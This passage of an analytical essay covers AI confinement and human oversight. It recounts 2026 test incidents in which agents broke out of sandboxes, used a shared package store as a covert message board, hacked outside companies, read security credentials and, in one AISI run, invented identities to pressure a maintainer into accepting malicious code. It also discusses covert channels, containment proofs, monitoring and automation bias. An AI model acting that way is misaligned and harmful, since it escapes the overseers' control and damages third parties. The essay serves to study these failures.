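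Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without the message board, so we can't say how many of the 700 would have attempted something similar on their own. Ashery and colleagues could make that comparison in their experiment, where agents chose between two letters, but an investigation after the event can only reconstruct what happened.

This investigation was also limited in scope. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and nearly all of their data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information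 from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long and most with small gaps. No team could read that much in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by hand. I trust the broad outline, which two separate reports support, more than the exact shares of agents with each motive.

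The rates also don't carry over to ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off many of its products' protections to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It says that restoring its usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100 in this test. The company still paused some of its training in response to the incident.

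The Emergence World simulations (2026) are much weaker evidence about groups. The company behind them sells the remedy it recommends, and its reports describe only one run of each world, so readers can't tell whether a world turned out as it did because of its design or by chance. Ashery and colleagues repeated their ten-letter game between 20 and 40 times with each model, and different letters won. If they had run it only once with each model, they could easily have mistaken luck for a rule.

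### What a test of one agent can show

Testing agents one at a time is still useful. It can reveal that a model cheats on impossible tasks, which is how the July incident started. It can also reveal how an agent responds to other agents if the tester simulates them, for example by showing it a history of failed matches or a message from a stranger that says "GO". OpenAI says it is now building training of this kind to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

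She can't learn from this which messages and histories real agents will produce for one another. Nobody at OpenAI expected copies of an agent to interact, so nobody there set out to test how one would respond to hundreds of others offering jobs.

Numbers also change what a good result means. Suppose a test finds that an agent refuses to start an attack 999 times out of 1,000. With 1,200 agents, even if each decides independently, the chance that at least one starts is:

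$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

Once one agent has started the attack and posted its results, the others no longer decide independently. They are deciding whether to join something already under way, a situation the original test did not cover. Because a handful of agents is enough to begin the attack, preventing it requires nearly every agent to refuse.

Testing groups of agents is practical when they are copies of one model on one company's computers, but much harder when they belong to different owners. Bichler and colleagues needed 28 markets to pair seven algorithms. Twenty algorithms would need 210 pairs, or 1,540 groups of three, even without varying the instructions or what each agent could see. A shopkeeper can test her own pricing program, but what her customers pay will also depend on the programs her rivals use, and she may not know what those are.

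## Can an AI system be confined?

Confinement is appealing because people who can't foresee what an agent will do may still be able to limit what it can affect. It works well for a program that only reads scans. But in 2026 it failed repeatedly, for quite different reasons, with agents that testers had asked to break into computers.

### Limits on reach, actions and use

A limit on reach restricts which computers, files and people an AI system can affect. The usual method is to run the system in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests agents inside virtual machines that keep them away from the rest of its computer systems.

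A limit on actions determines what a system may do with the things it can reach. An agent might be allowed to read a company's accounts but need a person's approval to pay a bill. In a blog post, the engineer Marc Brooker argues for putting this limit outside the agent (Brooker, 2026). A model's reasoning has no effect until the model uses a tool, so an ordinary program with exact rules can decide which tools it may call and what it may do with them. Careful instructions to the model help, but he thinks they can't guarantee safety, because people build agents to be flexible. The United Nations University (UNU) likewise prefers blocking risky actions to telling a model to ask for permission first.

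Limits on use restrict the purposes an AI system can be used for. Developers add filters to their public models to block help with cyberattacks, and some laws ban certain uses. A user's purpose is hard for a machine to check. For example, a list of a program's weak points is equally useful to an engineer who wants to repair it and to a thief, and there is no sure way for a filter to distinguish their requests.

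### Lampson's problem

Computer scientists were working on confinement long before there were AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to anyone else, such as the program's owner. Lampson wanted a method that would work for any program, including one written to leak the data.

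Some leaks are obvious, such as a file that the owner can read later, but others are harder to spot. If the owner charges for the service, the program can hide information in the bill. For example, it could charge £100.37 for a £100 job to signal to the owner that the customer's profit margin is 37%. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can read a message in the machine's changing speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, because nobody intended the machine's speed to carry information. Even a tiny effect on speed is enough, though the message may take a long time to send.

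Forbidding a program to call on any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson called such total isolation "quite impractical". Programs need an operating system to do almost anything. He therefore let a confined program call on trusted ones, whose designers would have to list every possible channel and block each one. He doubted there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

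According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close most of the channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the computer unreasonably. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding alternative: accepting some leakage but limiting the amount.

AI makes confinement harder because people want the system's output to change what they do, so every useful output is a way for the system to affect the world. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) discusses a proposal to let a very capable AI answer only yes or no. This would greatly limit what the AI could communicate, but twenty such answers are enough to pick one item out of a million, and a single wrong "yes" to the question "Is this drug safe?" could kill people.

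OpenAI faced this trade-off before the July attack on Hugging Face. Its sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal store of software packages. The store could download from the internet, and the agents used it to get online. They also used it to leave messages for one another, which made it a storage channel in Lampson's sense, a place where one program can write and another can read.

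Agents in everyday use will share many places like the package store. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green, who compares the store to the email, chat and shared documents that personal agents can use. Green thinks these channels give a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, everything it needs.

Limiting an AI system's actions can also make it tiresome to use. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an article in Understanding AI, describes trying Claude Code, a programming agent that asked permission before running potentially harmful commands. The requests were often hard to understand and soon became annoying, so the writer largely switched them off by giving the agent blanket permission for many common commands.

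### Could a checker let only harmless actions through?

Instead of sealing a system off, one could check each program before it runs and allow only the harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no checker can judge every program correctly.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

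To see why, suppose that such a procedure existed. Somebody could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the prediction is yes and stops if it is no. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong.

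Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone itself.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful part. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops.
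4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm can't exist.

None of this is specific to AI. To apply it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world and could do at least one harmful thing. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain it.

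Whether an AI system can be confined depends heavily on the definition of "contain". Under one definition, a strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Locking the machine in a vault and never switching it on would keep it from harming anyone, but would not count as containment in this sense, because the machine could never act.

### What the proof leaves open

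The proof rules out a checker that handles every program, never makes a mistake and always finishes. Developers can still build a checker by dropping one of these requirements.

A checker can refuse any program it cannot clear. Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the result in effect makes the containment algorithm "unusable". The algorithm might never finish, but a time limit solves that. If the checker has no verdict after ten minutes, it refuses the program. This means it will also refuse some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a simple theoretical machine with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. A checker that gave up after a million steps would refuse it, although the machine only writes symbols.

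A checker can also accept only the kinds of program it can analyse. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers already prove that some programs, including ones that schedule trains, meet their specifications.

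In principle, limits on time and memory remove the halting problem. A computer with a fixed memory has a finite number of possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state with no new input and no randomness, it will repeat itself forever. In practice, nobody could check every state, because just 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A time limit is much more practical, because an operator who cuts an agent off after 100 actions doesn't need to predict whether it would stop on its own.

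The operator still has to know which of the 100 actions are harmful, whereas the proof assumes a harmful operation that everyone can recognise. Limiting the agent's time doesn't show whether an email is harmful, since that may depend on who reads it.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checkers are possible, with a small rate of error, and note that people happily use smartphones without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. But they doubt that restricting the programs a superintelligence can run would work, because problems such as epidemics and climate change are too broad. CSER replies that even a machine better than humans at every routine task would not need to run arbitrary programs. That reply does not fit today's coding agents well, since their job is to write and run new programs.

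A sandbox avoids much of this dispute because it is meant to contain a program without having to predict what the program will do. The theorem doesn't show that sandboxes must fail, so their record in practice is better evidence of whether they do.

### Five test failures

In 2026, four developers and AISI disclosed that models had acted against real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. The details come from OpenAI's account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and press reports on Meta and Google.

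| Who disclosed it | Intended boundary | What happened to the boundary | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolated virtual computers with no internet access | Defeated: agents exploited a previously unknown flaw | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert |
| Anthropic | A simulated exercise with no internet access | Misconfigured: the internet was available | Anthropic, when it reviewed past tests |
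| AISI | A sandbox around AISI's own systems; agents expected to keep to the task | Deliberately opened: internet access on, misuse filters off; the sandbox itself held | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Meta | A test with no internet access | Misconfigured: the internet was available | Unclear |
| Google | A test run by an outside company | Unclear | Unclear |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors. Fortune (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular accidentally gave Meta's model internet access. Huo (2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Google confirmed that its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, during a test that Willison says Irregular also ran. Irregular was also Anthropic's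 testing partner, so the Meta, Anthropic and Google cases are not independent evidence of how often confinement fails.

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Three of them reached real organisations, and each responded differently. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautious about calling this progress, because these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

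AISI ran one challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

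### Bad engineering or unforeseen behaviour?

Many commentators see these failures as ordinary engineering faults. A technology law scholar argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026) that people who don't specify what software may do should not be surprised when it tries everything. Computer scientists have known this for decades. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* recommends established remedies, such as giving each program only the access it needs.

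The details often support them. Anthropic's instructions did not limit where its models could look, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the message board but decided not to stop the test.

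It is hard to specify limits for a system whose methods nobody chose. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that current agents can also respond differently to the same input. Designers can block only the routes they think of. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI blocked a route its agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package store. By 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuilt store, agents were online again and had a new message board. AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it to approach real people.

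Security engineers often respond by listing what a system may do and forbidding everything else, so they don't need to foresee every route they should block. This is better, but it doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI had deliberately permitted the package store, and a designer who approves a tool for one purpose may not realise what else an agent can do with it.

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That description is convenient for a company that sells the models, but it is reasonable given the open connection. The connection explains how the models got out, but not what they did afterwards. A scan-reading program accidentally connected to the internet would just keep reading scans. Better engineering would probably have prevented most of these incidents, but the models' behaviour determined how much harm a mistake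 could do.

Researchers disagree about whether these incidents mean that people are losing control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who had been sceptical of such claims, now accept that companies apply basic controls less well than they had expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak ones, The Indian Express reports. They still don't think humans are losing control, because the agents were working on tasks that people had set and people could still intervene. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, disagrees. In Hindustan Times, he calls the incidents "significant loss of control events" and points out that OpenAI's agents took over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure.

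As the Indian Express article suggests, the case for slowing AI development becomes much stronger if agents start to defeat serious attempts to control them. The Anthropic, AISI and Meta incidents don't test this, because the route to the internet was already open. OpenAI's agents did defeat a boundary that the company relied on, which is worrying because OpenAI is a leading developer. But the company had missed or dismissed several warnings, so the incident doesn't show that a well-run sandbox would have failed.

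### Noticing in time

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026), Verma argues that AI laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Verma adds that people can't contain or control what they can't see. Taken literally, this is a little too strong, because secure confinement holds whether or not anyone is monitoring it. But without a way to detect a breach, nobody can know that the confinement is secure.

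The delays in 2026 support Verma's argument. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April, but the company did not identify it until 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet in May, and the company began stopping the relevant tests on 19 July. AISI, whose agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, did better and shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

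Lampson saw part of this difficulty in 1973. Customers can tell from wrong results that a program does its job badly, but they usually see no sign that it leaks data. Rare failures are also easy to miss in a large number of tests. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six.

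People also have to act on what monitoring detects. OpenAI's tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who saw it did not stop the test. Both AISI and OpenAI now plan to invest in monitoring that can catch misbehaviour sooner. Agents must not be able to interfere with that monitoring. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's own security monitoring tool. If agents could use such credentials to tamper with the monitoring, its records would no longer be reliable evidence of what they had done.

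Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes, as a practical standard, that the people responsible must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions within the time the operation allows. An hour may be quick enough for a research test but far too slow for a system that trades shares. The standard doesn't require anyone to prove that the system meant to disobey.

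Organisations can test part of this in advance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and have stopped acting. The drill should include agents that work as a team, because one may carry on after another has stopped. An agent's reply that it has stopped is not enough if it can still use its tools. The organisation also needs a way to continue essential work while the agents are off, or it may be reluctant to give the order.

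## Does working in partnership keep people in control?

People who work with an AI system as a partner usually hope that the two will do better than either would alone, and that the person will make the final decisions. They may get only one of these. A doctor may get better results with an AI system while barely reading what she approves, or she may have full authority over decisions that the system would have made better.

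### Do people and machines do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

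On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But people working with AI scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

When people alone outperformed the AI, the two working together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations.

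One of the experiments gave people the same kind of AI help with different tasks. When classifying bird pictures, the AI alone was 73% accurate and people alone were 81% accurate, but together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people alone managed only 55%. Together they reached 69%, so people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. If the AI's mistakes and people's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of the two would be right about 95% of the bird pictures and 88% of the reviews. A person who always knew which to believe could reach those figures, and people came close with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

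In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. A person who decides last can change the result, but she also needs to know when to change it.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people had to choose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when people had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

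Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative, meaning it did not produce text, images or code. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since used AI agents to collect and analyse newer experiments with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they report much the same pattern across 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. But the new set of papers hardly overlaps with the old one, so the agreement between them is some further evidence for the pattern.

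Trials with doctors suggest the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But the trial did not show that physicians using AI did better than the AI alone.

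### When does a human check help?

Suppose a machine answers every case and a person can then change the answer. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of the machine's right answers that she spoils. Without her, the share of right answers is 1 − *e*. With her, it is:

$$(1-e)(1-s) + ce$$

The second figure is higher than the first only if:

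$$ce > s(1-e)$$

If a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40 of them but spoils 60 of the 900 right answers, 880 answers end up right, compared with 900 for the machine alone. The reviewer spoils only one in 15 right answers, but right answers outnumber errors nine to one, so the reviewer still spoils more answers than they correct.

When a machine is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors improves the results only if she spoils fewer than about 4.4% of its right answers. When the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.4%. In 1,000 cases, she corrects four of its ten errors, so spoiling four of the 990 right answers cancels the benefit. She can therefore go from helping to harming because the machine has improved, even if she is as good at her job as before.

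We can try the formula on an experiment that Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the answer and cited sources of CORA, an assistant built on a language model, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time:

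| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician finally right | Physician finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |

Here *e* is 12.5%, *c* is about 34% and *s* is about 10%. The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's errors and made 67 that it had not made, so together they got 36 fewer answers right than CORA would have alone. To do better than CORA alone, they would have had to keep *s* below 4.8%.

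In 61 of the 67 cases, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's correct one. Wrong advice led physicians to abandon a correct answer only 17 times. Too little trust therefore led to more wrong answers than too much. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found such distrust of algorithms, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

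These results might not carry over to harder questions. The physicians' questions came from public collections, which may have been in the model's training data. On open-ended questions about newer cases, a version of CORA built on the same family of models got 62.2% right, so a physician checking those answers would have many more errors to catch.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with 1,000 cases, the check is worth having if the average corrected error would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as the average spoiled answer. If one of the 40 corrected errors was a fatal dose and the 60 spoiled answers led only to repeat blood tests, the hospital should keep the reviewer even though accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. It may also have reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a legal duty to have a person oversee the decision.

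The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time, and it treats *c* and *s* as fixed, although they depend on how she works. If she approves everything, both are zero, the results are exactly as good as the machine's, and nobody could tell from them that she had stopped reading.

### Why people miss the machine's mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may act on a wrong suggestion, or they may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

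Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) that came with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and included far more errors than a system in clinical use would make, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts but doesn't measure how often this happens at work.

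AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median reader caught 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but 39% with AI support that failed to flag them.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, each trained for 20 hours to use AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations to which the researchers had added serious errors in three of the six cases.

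Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed advice chose the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but that may be only part of the explanation, because the physicians given flawed advice also went without good advice on three cases. No group worked without the model, so we can't tell how far the errors pulled those physicians below their unaided level. There was no untrained group either, so the trial doesn't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that it wasn't enough to make bad advice harmless.

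Several remedies have some support. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the ratings came from three other language models, so these physicians were still relying partly on AI to decide when to doubt ChatGPT's recommendations.

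Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises. But it doesn't remove the problem, as the CORA experiment shows. All the physicians recorded their own answers first. When CORA was wrong, those who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of its citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a source that looks relevant can lead an expert to drop a correct answer.

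How well people catch an AI's mistakes seems to depend on how much work checking takes. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the machine's output was easy compared with doing the task. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Time pressure can also make errors larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further off.

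Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot before consultations. A statistical test could not distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so they were probably not copying its assessments wholesale, though the test could easily have missed occasional copying.

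### A different division of work

In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI software did better than radiologists working without it. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for examinations that scored 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

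Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Radiologists could find more cancers overall and still miss dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers. These are cancers found after a woman has a clear screening result and before her next screening is due.

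The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000 women, and the other group had 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that the rate with AI support was no more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 18% higher. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and the same share of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups.

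The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show that the partnership did better than AI would have on its own. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. It is still much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment with written cases, because it followed real patients in a national screening programme.

The division of work probably helped. In most of the decision experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. In MASAI, the software sorted the examinations and marked places worth looking at, while radiologists made the diagnosis. They could inspect a marked area with little effort, but checking a written diagnosis, as Sánchez points out, takes much the same reasoning as making one. He offers this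 as a possible reason why AI has helped more with scans than with open-ended cases, though no trial has tested that explanation directly.

Other evidence suggests that dividing the work may help, but it is not conclusive. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave person and machine separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis also found better results in experiments with some division of labour, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

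The arrangement did give the software some influence, because its score determined which examinations got a second reader, under a rule that people had set beforehand. A radiologist who read a low-risk examination alone still made the final decision, but she no longer had a colleague who might catch her mistake. It took a trial with some 100,000 women to find out whether that was safe, because nobody could have judged it from one examination.

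*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that kept human and machine judgement further apart. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their first readings. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, though this method doesn't save the second radiologist's time.

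### Do people lose the skill to check?

A person with automatic heating can go back to the manual dial only if he remembers how to use it. Similarly, a doctor who has stopped checking the evidence herself may no longer notice when the machine is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The study covered only examinations that doctors did without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

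Nineteen experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of them before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they measured.

The dispute is about what caused the change in detection. Nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and detection may have been changing anyway. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and says it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

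A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more:

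| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among inexperienced doctors while they used the software. After they stopped using it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who expects help most of the time may look less carefully when she has none, then recover once the help has gone for good. If so, the Polish result reflects a change of habit more than a loss of ability, though the effect is the same for patients examined without the software in the meantime.

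The Norwegian trial can't settle the matter. Its experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, where this kind of software has brought much of its benefit in other trials and where a loss of vigilance might show first. Its results are also statistically compatible with a modest decline among experienced doctors.

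Trainees are a separate case, because they may never acquire a skill that the machine supplies. But in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better on measures of quality. They studied only six doctors and relied on past records. All of this research concerns one visual task, so it provides little evidence about whether people lose the ability to write, program or reason through a diagnosis.

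### When approval becomes a formality

A reviewer exercises judgement if her decision depends on the case in front of her and can change what happens. She needs the skill and time to form her own view, and she must be free to say no without having to justify every refusal when approvals need no explanation. If a hospital gives her 30 seconds for a case that takes ten minutes to check, her approval is a formality, however conscientious she is. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that people aren't always the effective and consistent reviewers that the idea of a human in the loop assumes.

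Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians override the AI and test how well they work without it, though he says both measures still need validation. Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its answers and one who never reads them will approve 100%. A sample of 100 answers has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no errors, in which case both reviewers will have the same approval rate.

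An organisation could run a better test by borrowing from the trials. It could slip in some answers that it knows to be wrong, make sure they go no further, and count how many the reviewer catches, which gives an estimate of *c*. To estimate *s*, it could look at the answers she changed and find out later which version was right. It would need to repeat the test because her skill and attention may change, and the machine may change too. People who supervise software agents could use the same method, particularly if they give the agents more freedom over time.

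If a reviewer catches almost none of the planted errors, the organisation is already deferring to the machine, even if it calls the arrangement a partnership. The organisation can give her more time, divide the work differently, or accept that it is deferring and stop counting on her to catch mistakes. Leaving things as they are is the most dangerous choice, because other people may take less care when they think somebody is checking.

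## When should a person follow the machine, and when should the machine give way?

In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked whether a human pilot or an AI copilot should have the final say in an emergency. If the two disagree with only seconds to act, one must give way. Aviation regulators settled a similar question long before the book appeared, after an accident in which two crews obeyed different authorities.

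### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft, estimates whether they will come too close and, if so, gives the crew a spoken order to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry the system, the units coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

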